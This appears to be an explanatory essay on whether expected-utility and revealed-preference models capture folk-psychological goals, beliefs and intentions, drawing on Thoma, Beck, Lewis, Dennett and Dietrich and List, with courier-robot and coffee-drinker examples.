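# Goals and Beliefs versus Preferences and Probabilities: Can Rational Choice Models Capture Goal-Directed Agency?

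## Two ways of describing an agent

An agent, in the broadest sense, is a being that can act. Most philosophy of agency concerns the narrower capacity to act intentionally, in order to bring something about. There are two vocabularies for describing this capacity. The older one is folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what agents do by their beliefs, desires, goals and intentions. (Decision theorists use the term without the disparaging sense it has in some other parts of philosophy.) In folk psychology, a person sets a goal, forms beliefs about how to reach it and acts on them. The newer vocabulary is that of rational choice models, which describe an agent as choosing the option with the highest expected utility, given its preferences and probabilities. Thoma's *Decision Theory* traces these models from the study of consumer choice, where they helped explain the demand for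 insurance, to work on voting, court decisions and education.

Researchers now apply both vocabularies to artificial agents. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and that a drone with a friendly goal is still dangerous if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. So it matters what in a machine counts as a goal and what counts as a belief. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), a belief represents how the world is, while a desire represents a situation to be brought about, ranks several such situations, or assigns them utilities. The first account of desire comes from folk psychology and the other two from rational choice models. The dispute is over whether these accounts are interchangeable.

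### Beliefs, desires, goals and intentions

A folk-psychological explanation pairs something the agent wants with a belief about how to get it. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) gives the example of someone who drinks from the mug in front of her because she wants coffee and believes that the mug contains coffee. Her desire and belief cause the action and are also her reasons for it, so an onlooker who learns of them understands why she drank. Philosophers have long set out this kind of explanation as a practical syllogism, an idea they take from Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the major premise corresponds to the agent's goal and the minor premise to the agent's view of how to attain it.

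Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit, a distinction that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses to sort states of mind in general. A belief is supposed to fit the world. If someone believes a mug holds coffee and it turns out to hold tea, the belief was wrong and they should drop it. The direction is reversed for a desire, so wanting coffee when there is none isn't a mistake, and the world has to change to fit the desire.

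A desire inclines an agent towards an outcome but doesn't settle whether the agent will pursue it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, Janet craves a yellow mango but has run out of mangoes and is not willing to go shopping. An intention settles what the agent will do or pursue, and the agent does not lightly reconsider it. An agent can have an intention well before acting on it. *Intention* (2009), in the same encyclopedia, gives the example of a writer who intends to review a book but has not yet opened it.

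Ordinary English speakers distinguish quite sharply between desire and intention. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, found that they attend to the content of the attitude, its place in reasoning and how committed the agent seems. People can want almost anything, including things that only others can do, but they intend their own actions. In a sample of news text, what followed verbs of intention (intend, plan, decide) referred to the agent in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for verbs of desire (want, wish, hope). Malle and Knobe also asked students to fill in missing verbs. When a sentence about Carl and a large charity donation followed from a stated reason, 97 per cent chose a verb of intention, compared with 43 per cent when Carl still knew little about charities. Commitment also had a large effect. For a woman moving to Europe, 84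 per cent chose a verb of intention if she had already given notice at work, but only 15 per cent did if the move was a childhood dream for "some day". These findings concern concepts, so they leave open whether a brain contains two separate kinds of state, but they do show that everyday vocabulary separates desire from intention in a way that affects how people judge one another. For example, a person who intends both to attend a talk and to go running at three o'clock has made a mistake, but merely wanting to do both is not a mistake.

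A goal is a future outcome that an agent represents and has adopted, and that guides what it does over time. Goals are about outcomes, as desires are, but they also involve commitment, as intentions do. A person who buys a lottery ticket can have the goal of winning the jackpot, but Malle and Knobe argue that, strictly speaking, she cannot intend to win, because she does not control whether she wins. Goal-setting means adopting, ranking, revising or abandoning goals.

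Psychologists disagree about how much having a goal requires. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* gives two definitions, a broad one that includes the set point for body temperature and a narrower one that covers only states of affairs an individual intends to attain through action. *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) discusses a definition by the psychologists Elliot and Fryer that is close to the one above. Elliot and Fryer define a goal as a mental representation of something in the future that the organism has committed itself to approach or avoid, and this representation influences present behaviour. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner rejected this view. He took "I am looking for my glasses" to be short for something like "when I have done this in the past, I have found my glasses". Ramnerö and Törneke, who also write as behaviourists, admit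 that Skinner's account fits badly with a goal such as world peace, which nobody has ever experienced. But they also question what a representation of the future represents, given that the future has no features yet.

### Preferences, utilities and credences

Decision theory starts from comparisons. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and an agent is indifferent between two options when it ranks neither above the other. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. To find the expected utility of an action, one takes the utility of each outcome the action might have, multiplies it by the credence in the state of the world that would produce that outcome, and adds up the results:

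EU(A) = Σ p(S) · u(A, S)

Here S ranges over the possible states of the world, p(S) is the agent's credence in S, and u(A, S) is the utility of the outcome of doing A in state S.

The sum makes sense only if the utilities represent more than the order of the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles. The first gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and the second gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes unchanged but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 to 3.

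John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get more informative numbers out of preferences. They used lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We then offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and adjust the probabilities until they are indifferent. If they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at the bottom and Cardiff at the top.

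Their theorem gives the conditions under which this procedure works for a whole set of preferences. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or being indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, there is some mixture of A and C that it likes exactly as much as B.
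- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that, in Levine's statement of the result,

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω) · u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) · u(ω)

where L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, ω runs over the outcomes, and L(ω) is the probability that lottery L gives to ω. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit: one may replace u by au + b for any positive a, much as one converts Celsius into Fahrenheit. It follows that a utility of 10 means nothing by itself, and that nobody can compare one agent's 10 with another's without further assumptions.

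The theorem proves that if an agent's ranking of all lotteries obeys the axioms, then expected utility can represent that ranking. It doesn't describe how the agent reaches its choices, and whether a rational agent must obey the axioms is a separate dispute.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage replaced lotteries with acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. He proved that if preferences among these acts satisfy a longer list of axioms, they determine a unique set of probabilities as well as a utility function. The idea is that someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize must think heads more likely.

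### The proposed translation

Given these results, a theorist can propose to translate folk psychology into decision theory. Goals become revealed preferences, which an observer defines by, or infers from, what the agent chooses or would choose. Beliefs become probability assignments, and choosing becomes maximising expected utility. On this translation, the coffee drinker assigns a high probability to there being coffee in the mug and prefers drinking coffee to not drinking it.

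The philosopher David Lewis thought the fit was close. In 1974 he described decision theory as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", in a tidier form. Thoma reports that nearly all decision theorists and philosophers of social science still believe something similar, and argues that they are mistaken.

The phrase "defines by, or infers from" covers two seriously conflicting views. On the choice-pattern view, preferences, utilities and credences only redescribe choices, while on the mental-state view they are real states of mind that explain choices. If preferring tea to coffee just is choosing tea over coffee, then the preference cannot also be what led to the choice. Those who hold the mental-state view can explain the choice, but they must say what the states are. Thoma notes that some think it is enough for preferences to play the role of desires in a model that fits the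 agent's choices well. Others hold that decision theory describes a real process of reasoning, or some other mental process that one could trace independently of the model.

Folk psychology also has separate words for desires, goals and intentions, but the translation has to put all three into a single preference ordering. Goal-setting has no counterpart in expected utility theory, which takes the agent's ends as an input. As Thoma explains in the handbook chapter, the theory places no requirement on the content of those ends and only rules out certain combinations of preferences.

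### A courier robot

A courier robot has to deliver a parcel across a river. It can choose a bridge route, which takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 50 if it is closed, or a ring road, which always takes 30.

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Take the ring road | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Suppose the robot minimises expected minutes, and let p be its credence that the bridge is open. The expected time by the bridge is 20p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 30p. This is less than 30 exactly when p is greater than 2/3. With a credence of 0.8, the expected time is 26 minutes, so the robot takes the bridge.

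In everyday terms, the robot crosses the bridge because it has the goal of delivering the parcel quickly and believes that the bridge is open. This explanation is good but less exact than the calculation. At a credence of 0.6, the robot thinks the bridge is more likely open than closed, but the expected time by the bridge is 32 minutes, so it should take the ring road. The phrase "believes that the bridge is open" doesn't specify how confident the robot must be before it should cross.

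The goal must also be made precise. Minimising expected minutes means using minus the number of minutes as the utility function, so each extra minute lowers utility by the same amount. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's terms, the robot is indifferent between a certain 30 minutes and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of 20 minutes and a one-third chance of 50. A robot that cared only about arriving within 40 minutes would never have a reason to risk the bridge, though a dispatcher might describe both robots as trying to be on time. Someone who only saw a robot cross the bridge could explain the crossing with many different pairs of goal and belief.

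The table omits some of what folk psychology would describe. The robot may have decided on the bridge before setting out and be ignoring small changes in the traffic news, or it may have dropped another delivery to make this one. To represent choices over time, modellers replace the single choice with a policy, a rule that gives an agent's next action for every history of observations and actions. They often treat the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. For the courier, the states could record which junction it has reached and whether the bridge is open, and the reward could be minus one for each minute on the road. However complex the policy is, someone still has to specify the goal in advance as a reward.

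*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats agency as rational, goal-driven behaviour, but only as a useful starting point that may not cover the whole philosophical concept.

### Five positions

On the choice-pattern view, which is common in economics, leaving the causes of choice out of the model is an advantage because the same theory then applies to people, rats and pigeons. Lewis and many later philosophers hold instead that decision theory makes everyday psychology precise, so that utilities and credences are the desires and beliefs people already ascribe to one another. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that intentions coordinate an agent's plans and do not reduce to desires and beliefs. Others think decision theory's main omission is how agents choose their ends, and Levine observes that human beings choose and revise their goals as well as pursue them. Another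 view is that goal-directedness depends on the mechanisms inside an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes researchers who, guided by this view, look for goals in the internal states of neural networks.

Part of the disagreement is over the mathematical question of whether a utility function can express every goal. Another part is over how much of an agent's goals and beliefs an observer can recover from its behaviour. Psychologists can test whether people who have set themselves a goal still choose as utility maximisers would. It is also unclear whether forming a belief is the same as assigning a probability. A practical question is how well rational choice models fit existing AI systems.

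## The view that preferences are patterns in choice

In the 1930s, most economists used preferences to explain what people buy, although nobody could observe preferences and many economists doubted that anyone could measure utility. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) traces how this proposal grew into revealed preference theory. The philosophical form of that theory is the view that preferences are patterns in choice.

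### The weak axiom

Samuelson's main condition on choices is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket B when she could have afforded a different basket C, then she will buy C only when she cannot afford B. Suppose she always spends her whole budget, and write p·B for the cost of B at prices p. The axiom is then:

if she buys B at prices p and C at prices q, and p·C ≤ p·B, then q·B > q·C

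For example, a shopper has £10 a week to spend on fruit. In week 1 apples cost £1 and oranges £2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. In week 2 the prices swap. The table gives the cost of that basket and of two others she might buy in week 2.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 4 oranges | £10 | £8 |
| 1 apple, 8 oranges | £17 | £10 |
| 4 apples, 2 oranges | £8 | £10 |

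If she buys 1 apple and 8 oranges in week 2, her choices satisfy the axiom. She could have bought her old basket for £8, so she has revealed a preference for the new one. She did not reveal the opposite preference in week 1, because the new basket would have cost £17 then, which was more than she could afford. If she buys 4 apples and 2 oranges instead, she breaks the axiom, because each week she has bought one basket when she could have afforded the other.

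The weak axiom covers only two baskets at a time. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened it to exclude longer cycles, such as choosing B over C, C over D and D over B. He showed that the theory then has the same consequences for demand as the theory of preferences that Samuelson wanted to replace. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases, and economists now use such functions to predict choices in situations they have not observed. Beck remarks that a programme intended to eliminate utility ended up producing tools for deriving it.

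Utility calculated in this way summarizes choices and does not cause them. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Vredenburgh (2023) quotes in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, uses the term "Causal Utility Fallacy" for the idea that a person chooses b over a because b has more utility for her. On Binmore's account, we assign b the higher utility because she chooses it.

### Why leave the mind out?

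Samuelson held this view because he distrusted unobservable entities, whereas its modern defenders find it useful to treat the causes of choice as a black box. Thoma finds this motive in Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) and in the work of Don Ross and Christopher Clarke. They can hold the view without denying that people have minds. Clarke's *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* (2016) argues that one can treat preferences as shorthand for choices without accepting the more doubtful positivist doctrines that often go with that idea. As Beck points out, an economist who holds the view can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean a state of mind, because her theory concerns only a technical term that she uses at work.

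The main advantage of this view is its generality. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how each of these works. A theory that requires only consistent choices can cover all of them. It also applies to other animals and to firms, which have to pursue profit to survive in a competitive market, whatever their managers are like. Agents can be consistent without reasoning carefully. Thoma notes that agents who break the axioms risk accepting a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off, so learning or evolution could have removed many inconsistent habits.

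Some economists go further and hold that economics should use only choices as evidence. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Burkhard Schipper objects that standard economics itself has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. This objection counts against the restriction, but a theorist can drop the restriction and still define preferences as patterns in choice.

### Coffee, tea and the description of outcomes

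Generality alone won't persuade people who want folk-psychological explanations. Thoma argues that even they should read preferences as patterns in choice. The argument depends on how finely one has to describe an agent's options.

Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are in the kitchen on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain why. Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. These desires have coarse objects, such as "some coffee".

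Suppose the flatmate builds a decision model with only two outcomes, drinking coffee and drinking tea. The model would have to rank coffee above tea and also tea above coffee. He can't call her indifferent, because on each day she would have chosen the same drink even if he had mislaid it and she had to look for it. To make her choices consistent, he must describe the outcomes in more detail, such as coffee on a morning without a meeting and tea on a morning with one. To cover other mornings, he must add whether the milk is running low, whether she is late, and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is around.

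The preferences in a useful decision model usually rank very specific outcomes. If preferences are states of mind, people must have attitudes towards these outcomes, and Thoma doubts that they often do. Someone half asleep who makes coffee may think only of the taste. Making coffee also means leaving the house five minutes later, which belongs to the full description of the outcome but isn't part of what she intends, though she would have thought again if she had a meeting. She still acts intentionally, and perhaps quite rationally. There is also fairly solid evidence that people construct their preferences over complex options on the spot, when a researcher asks. In one psychological model, attention moves from one feature of an option to another until the running evaluation crosses a threshold, so the agent may never evaluate the option as a whole.

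Such specific attitudes would also explain very little. Thoma imagines a child who swaps one picture card of a mythical creature for another. An adult who asked why and was told "because I preferred it" would suspect the child was mocking them. The adult wants to know whether the card completes a set, helps in a later game or is just prettier. The adult can't tell from a preference for the whole outcome whether the child took the card because of a given feature or despite it.

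Thoma concludes that decision models can support folk-psychological explanations only indirectly. An observer collects many choices, notices that the agent chooses tea when she has meetings, and infers that she wants to stay calm. This inference works equally well whether preferences are patterns in choice or mental states that lead to choices. The two readings differ only when an agent acts against her preference, and then the preference doesn't explain what she did. Since the choice-pattern reading also covers the half-asleep coffee drinker, Thoma thinks it is better. The same reasoning extends to utilities and probabilities, which are assigned to the same specific outcomes.

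Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, replies that the flatmate need only add the meeting to the description. The model will still fail on a day when Thoma has a sore throat, but every such model is an idealisation, and this one may be good enough for its purpose. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), which went online before Hausman's article appeared in print, Thoma accepts that coarse descriptions often suffice. Thoma still claims that the descriptions that make an agent's choices consistent are not guaranteed to match what is on the agent's mind. This claim is more modest and harder to dispute, but it leaves open how often the two match.

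### What the agent believes

Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions. Critics of revealed preference theory use cases like this to argue that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs, so preferences cannot simply be choices.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes part of this by allowing beliefs, but not desires, into the model, and calls the result a "limited mentalism". Modellers must describe the options as the agent believes them to be, so they must say that Sam chose a spoonful of avocado. As Beck explains, Thoma requires descriptions to be consistent with the agent's beliefs and to include any feature that affects the choice, meaning that the agent would sometimes choose differently if it believed the feature to be absent.

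Beck thinks that desires have entered the model too. Sam believes the spoonful has many features, and the modeller includes only some of them. The obvious explanation of why these features affect Sam's choices is that Sam cares about them, so a list of relevant features is a list of motives under another name. This objection is not decisive, because a modeller could compile the list without naming any motive, by changing what Sam believes and observing what Sam chooses. But the modeller would then need to know what Sam believes, and can infer that from Sam's behaviour only by already knowing what Sam wants, so the concession gives up more than it first seems to.

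### Could mental states be just as general?

Beck also denies that generality favours the choice-pattern view. Functionalists hold that a state's causal role (what produces it and what it leads to) makes it a mental state, whatever its physical make-up. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend reading preferences as mental states, and Beck uses their functionalist version of this reading as a rival to the choice-pattern view. A functionalist can also ignore the details of the mechanism, stay neutral between psychological theories and keep economics separate from neuroscience, which are the three advantages Thoma claims for treating the causes of choice as a black box.

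Thoma uses the coffee case to argue against functionalists that such specific preferences don't play the role of everyday desires. Beck answers that they don't have to, because economic theory can define the role instead. On this view, the preference is the whole mechanism that leads the agent to choose coffee on quiet mornings and tea before meetings, even if the agent is aware of only part of it and parts of it are inactive on most days. Thoma would say that calling this mechanism a preference adds nothing, since we can equally suppose that the weighing leads directly to a choice.

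Beck agrees that the explanation is shallow for a single choice, but not for a large set of choices. A utility function that fits the whole set rules out every mechanism that could have produced only some of those choices, so it gives information about causes. But suppose an observer has seen the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit all the observed choices and still misdescribe her decision mechanism.

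This argument works well against anyone who equates preferences with choices that an agent has actually made. It works less well against Thoma, who also counts what the agent would choose. The coffee drinker would choose tea before a meeting, so Thoma can also say that the function is wrong. Hausman objects that a hypothetical choice isn't a choice. If someone is disposed to choose toast whenever they believe it is on offer, Hausman considers that disposition a mental preference already. At this point, Thoma and Hausman disagree more about terminology than about what the model should include.

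### Can a pattern explain a choice?

Critics say that preferences defined as choices cannot explain choices. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes the wrong theory of explanation. On a unificationist account, an explanation fits an event into a pattern that covers many others, and need not cite the event's cause. In a 1949 passage that Thoma quotes, the economist Ian Little similarly says that a map of England explains the terrain, although mapmakers construct it only from the terrain. Someone who knows the fruit shopper's utility function can see her week 2 purchase as one instance of a consistent response to prices. Thoma accepts this as an explanation, though a thin one.

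However, economists also cite preferences as causes. To account for this, some defenders of the choice-pattern view use a theory on which X causes Y if an intervention on X alone would change Y. Beck applies this theory to the independence axiom, which implies that someone who chooses coffee over tea should also choose an even chance of coffee over an even chance of tea. Suppose an experimenter intervenes on the first choice alone by moving the person's hand to the tea. The person still likes coffee as much as before, so they will still pick the gamble on coffee. The first choice therefore doesn't cause the second. Both have a common cause inside the person, which the experimenter didn't change and the choice-pattern view leaves out of the model. This seems to be Beck's best argument.

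A defender can instead claim that preferences link contexts to choices, so that a change of context causes a change of choice. Beck replies that the contexts then have to include states of mind, and borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony gives nothing towards a neighbourhood Christmas fair because he expects that nobody else will, and he is sorry that it won't take place. Vince gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is evidence that he would contribute if others did. This makes sense if regret is a clue to his motives, but it is hard to see why regret would be evidence if a preference is only a pattern in what he does.

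Vredenburgh has since given a different causal defence, which Beck does not discuss. Vredenburgh concedes that psychology often better explains why one person chose a particular option, and focuses instead on the combined effect of many people's choices. In a model by Thomas Schelling, agents from two groups live on a grid. Each agent stays where it is if the share of its neighbours from its own group meets a threshold, and otherwise moves to the nearest free cell where the threshold is met. When the groups are about equal in size and have the same threshold, a threshold above one third leads to segregation and a lower one to a random mix.

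The agents' motives for following the rule make no difference to this result. Some may be racists, while others may like a mixed neighbourhood as long as they are not heavily outnumbered. Vredenburgh argues that the disposition to move explains segregation better than any of these motives, because it covers all of them. Schelling's model is a toy model, so it shows only that such explanations are possible, but that is enough to answer the charge that preferences defined by behaviour can never be causes.

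A functionalist could reply that the disposition to move is a coarse state of mind. Vredenburgh answers that functionalism ascribes minds to things that intuitively lack them, and that some dispositions belong partly to the surroundings. Herbert Simon's ant, for example, takes a complicated path across a beach because the beach is complicated. This answer is weaker when an agent behaves in much the same way in very different surroundings.

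### An agent whose workings are unknown

Suppose a company hires a courier robot and the manufacturer won't disclose the software. On the choice-pattern view, the company can still learn a lot about the robot's preferences. It can log the robot's routes, check them for consistency, fit a utility function to journey times and tolls, and predict which other routes the robot will choose. The method is the same whether the software is a neural network or a list of rules, and the company doesn't first have to decide whether the robot has a mind. Even Hausman grants Guala's point that one can ascribe preferences to committees, animals and robots as dispositions that depend on beliefs, and accepts that a mental-state account covers only human preferences.

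The company needs to know what the robot registers, as Thoma would agree. If the robot drives up to a closed bridge, it may have gambled on the bridge being open, or its map may be out of date. The company can't tell which from a log of the robot's routes, so it would have to inspect the map, or give the robot different maps and see whether its route changes.

Predictions also depend on which situations the log covers. If the robot has worked only in light traffic, the company doesn't know what the robot would do in heavy traffic, even though that is part of its preferences on Thoma's definition.

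The view also does not distinguish a robot that plans each trip towards a destination from one that looks up every turn in a table, if the two would always make the same choices. Perhaps only the planner represents its destination and so has a goal. A city forecasting congestion from thousands of robots can ignore this difference, for the reason Vredenburgh gives about motives in Schelling's model. But the difference matters to an engineer predicting what one robot will do after a software change, because the same change could affect a planner and a table quite differently.

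## The view that decision theory makes everyday psychology precise

People predict one another's behavior with a rough theory that nobody has to teach them. They assume that someone who wants a drink and can see one will usually reach for it, and that people mostly believe what they see. According to David Lewis, decision theory puts this common-sense theory into a tidier form.

### Lewis's platitudes

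In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the mass and charge of each of his particles. These facts include his physical history and which events in him depend on which others. The task is to work out from them what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean.

Lewis looks for the beliefs and desires that best fit a general theory of persons. Dietrich and List quote his remark that decision theory draws out the consequences of "certain well-chosen platitudes about belief, desire, preference, and choice". One platitude is that people do whatever they think will best serve their desires, which decision theorists restate as maximising expected utility. Other platitudes concern what is reasonable to believe and want. A person should mostly believe what their senses give them evidence for, and should want the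 kinds of things that someone with their history would want.

Lewis needs these extra platitudes because actions fit too many explanations. Suppose Karl opens an umbrella. He may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep off the rain, but he would do the same if he wanted to get wet and believed that umbrellas attract rain. Karl has seen umbrellas work, so the platitude about evidence rules out the second explanation. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* attacks an argument, often linked with Lewis and the philosopher Donald Davidson, that gives a central role to theorems like Savage's. The umbrella example shows why such theorems are not enough without assumptions about what is reasonable.

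Lewis, a functionalist, holds that a state is a desire if it typically plays the role that the platitudes assign to desires. Karl can sometimes act foolishly and still have desires, but a kind of state that hardly ever played that role would not be desire.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and assuming that it will act accordingly. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a detailed summary of his argument, contrasts this with predicting from the laws of physics and with assuming that a thing will work as its designer intended.

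*The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that turns towards the kitchen when its battery light comes on. An owner who takes the intentional stance supposes that the robot wants to recharge and that it believes its docking station is in the kitchen. If she remembers leaving a bin in front of the station, she knows to move the bin.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. Even a thermostat has a few in a very thin sense. If someone connected its control mechanism to a water tank, the state that used to mean "too hot" would mean "too full". The internal states of a robot with cameras and many ways of acting are much harder to give new meanings, because they fit its surroundings in far more detail. Dennett sees no point between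 the thermostat and a person at which real belief begins.

However, Dennett doesn't think belief is merely a matter of interpretation. He imagines Martians who predict everything people do from physics alone, and argues that they would miss a real pattern in human behaviour, which anyone who takes the intentional stance can see. He treats whether brains contain separate parts that match particular beliefs and desires as a further empirical question. This places him between the choice-pattern view and the mental-state view, because he holds that desires are real but that an observer finds them in what the agent does.

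Dennett's view is less closely tied to decision theory than Lewis's, because Dennett declined to define rationality. Datteri points out that even an observer who defined it as maximising expected utility would have to specify the options, their consequences and their utilities before predicting anything precisely. Datteri also argues that one can treat a system as rational without attributing a mind to it. The psychologist John Anderson, for example, predicts how human memory behaves by supposing that it retrieves needed information as well as its computational limits allow, without supposing that memory desires anything. So a model that treats something as a maximiser can predict well without describing its desires, and defenders of the mental-state view need to say what else makes a state a preference.

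### Roles and judgements

Dietrich and List answer that preferences are states that motivate an agent's actions, as desires do, and that we have reason to believe they exist when our best explanations of behaviour include them. Daniel Hausman, James Joyce and Richard Bradley give a more demanding answer, that a preference is a judgement that one option is better than another, taking into account everything the agent regards as relevant.

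The half-asleep coffee drinker is a hard case for the judgement account. She hasn't weighed anything up that morning, so on that account she has no preference for coffee unless she formed the judgement earlier. On the functionalist account, she needs only a state that moves her towards coffee but would have let her choose tea before a meeting. But when an agent has made an overall judgement, citing it explains more, because it shows how the option looked to her in light of her reasons and makes sense of someone who thinks tea would be better but drinks coffee anyway.

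Hausman also sees less need to prove that such states exist. Dietrich and List report that he regards utilities and credences as part of common-sense reality, like tables and chairs, because their role in economics is almost identical to that of desires and beliefs in everyday life. Dietrich and List accept the similarity but think a sceptic could doubt all of these states at once, so they look for an argument that would convince an economist who cares only about predicting choices.

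### The comparison with electrons

Dietrich and List's main opponents are Gul and Pesendorfer, who hold that only choices can count as evidence in economics and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that what counts as evidence can change in any science. Physicists regarded the Higgs boson as purely theoretical until they built instruments that could detect it. Economists could likewise use as evidence what people say about their choices, or measurements of their bodies and brains.

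A theory can also be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, study broken pots to learn how a society lived. Psychologists and linguists stopped limiting their theories to observable behaviour decades ago, after Noam Chomsky criticised Skinner's account of language. Linguists use unobservable mental structures to explain why children hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes that random trial and error would produce.

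Dietrich and List's main argument concerns what a theory commits its users to. Roughly, they count something as a commitment of a theory if it appears in every acceptable way of making the theory true. Quarks are a commitment of particle physics in this sense. Almost every theory in microeconomics includes a relation or function that represents preferences or beliefs. Researchers in other sciences provisionally accept that the things their best theories posit are real. Dietrich and List conclude that economists should do the same unless they doubt the theories themselves.

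An opponent could accept that a utility function corresponds to something real but deny that it is anything mental. The reply relies on functionalism, according to which a state that motivates action in the right way just is a preference. Dietrich and List add that a weaker premise would be enough: that motivating action in this way is good evidence of a mental state.

Even with that premise, the comparison with physics seems to assume part of what it should prove. An electron causes the trail of droplets in a cloud chamber. If "electron" were only a summary of such trails, physicists would not treat electrons as hidden causes. Defenders of the choice-pattern view think that a utility function only summarises a pattern of choices, and they can agree that the pattern is real. To refute them, one has to show that preferences cause choices, which doesn't follow from the fact that every model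 contains a utility function.

Dietrich and List do better with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes large apples chooses the medium one from a bowl with a large, a medium and a small apple. When only the medium and small apples are left, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples yields both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, may want the host's approval, or may have complicated preferences about apples in particular settings. The choices fit all three explanations, but a truthful guest could tell us which is correct.

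Thoma could answer that hypothetical choices separate some of these explanations. A guest who only wants approval might take the large apple when nobody is looking, while a guest who cares about politeness would not. But two explanations that predict the same choices in every possible situation could still differ about what goes on in the guest's mind and what the guest would sincerely report. Dietrich and List concede that in the simplest case, with perfectly consistent choices and no risk, exactly one preference ordering fits the choices. Whether that ordering is also a state of mind is then mainly a metaphysical question.

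They don't want to replace psychology with neuroscience either. If a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we can say that it wants to eat and believes there is food there. If the smell of food comes from the living room instead, we expect the cat to go there. Making the same adjustment to a description of the cat's neurons would require an unmanageable amount of information.

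### Desires for properties

This view is harder to defend if, as Thoma argues, everyday desires have coarse objects while the preferences in a decision model are for very specific outcomes. In 1991 the philosopher Philip Pettit had already proposed an amendment that helps to answer this objection. Pettit argued that people desire outcomes for their properties, so an everyday explanation of a choice has to mention those properties. Someone prefers one flat to another because it is quiet or close to work, and a ranking of the flats alone leaves out that reason.

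Dietrich and List have since turned the idea into a formal theory, which they call reason-based. At any time, some set M of properties motivates the agent. Write M(x) for the properties in M that option x has. The agent also has a weighing relation, ≥, which compares sets of properties. Her preferences while M motivates her are then:

x ≽ y if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y)

Modelling the coffee drinker requires only two properties, the taste of coffee and the calm that tea brings. On quiet mornings only taste motivates her, and before a meeting both do.

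| | Quiet morning | Morning with a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Motivating properties of coffee | taste | taste |
| Motivating properties of tea | none | calm |
| Her choice | coffee | tea |

If her weighing relation ranks taste above nothing and calm above taste, it yields both choices without her needing a prior attitude to an outcome as specific as tea on a morning with a meeting. The properties can also depend on the other options. Sen's guest, for example, may care about an apple's size and also about not taking the largest one in the bowl.

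The theory has testable consequences. Dietrich and List show that, given a technical condition on which sets of properties can motivate the agent, a single weighing relation generates all her preferences exactly when two principles hold. First, she is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, if a new property begins to motivate her, her ranking of two options that both lack it stays the same. For example, if the coffee drinker starts to care about buying from a local farm, and neither drink comes from one, she should rank the drinks as before.

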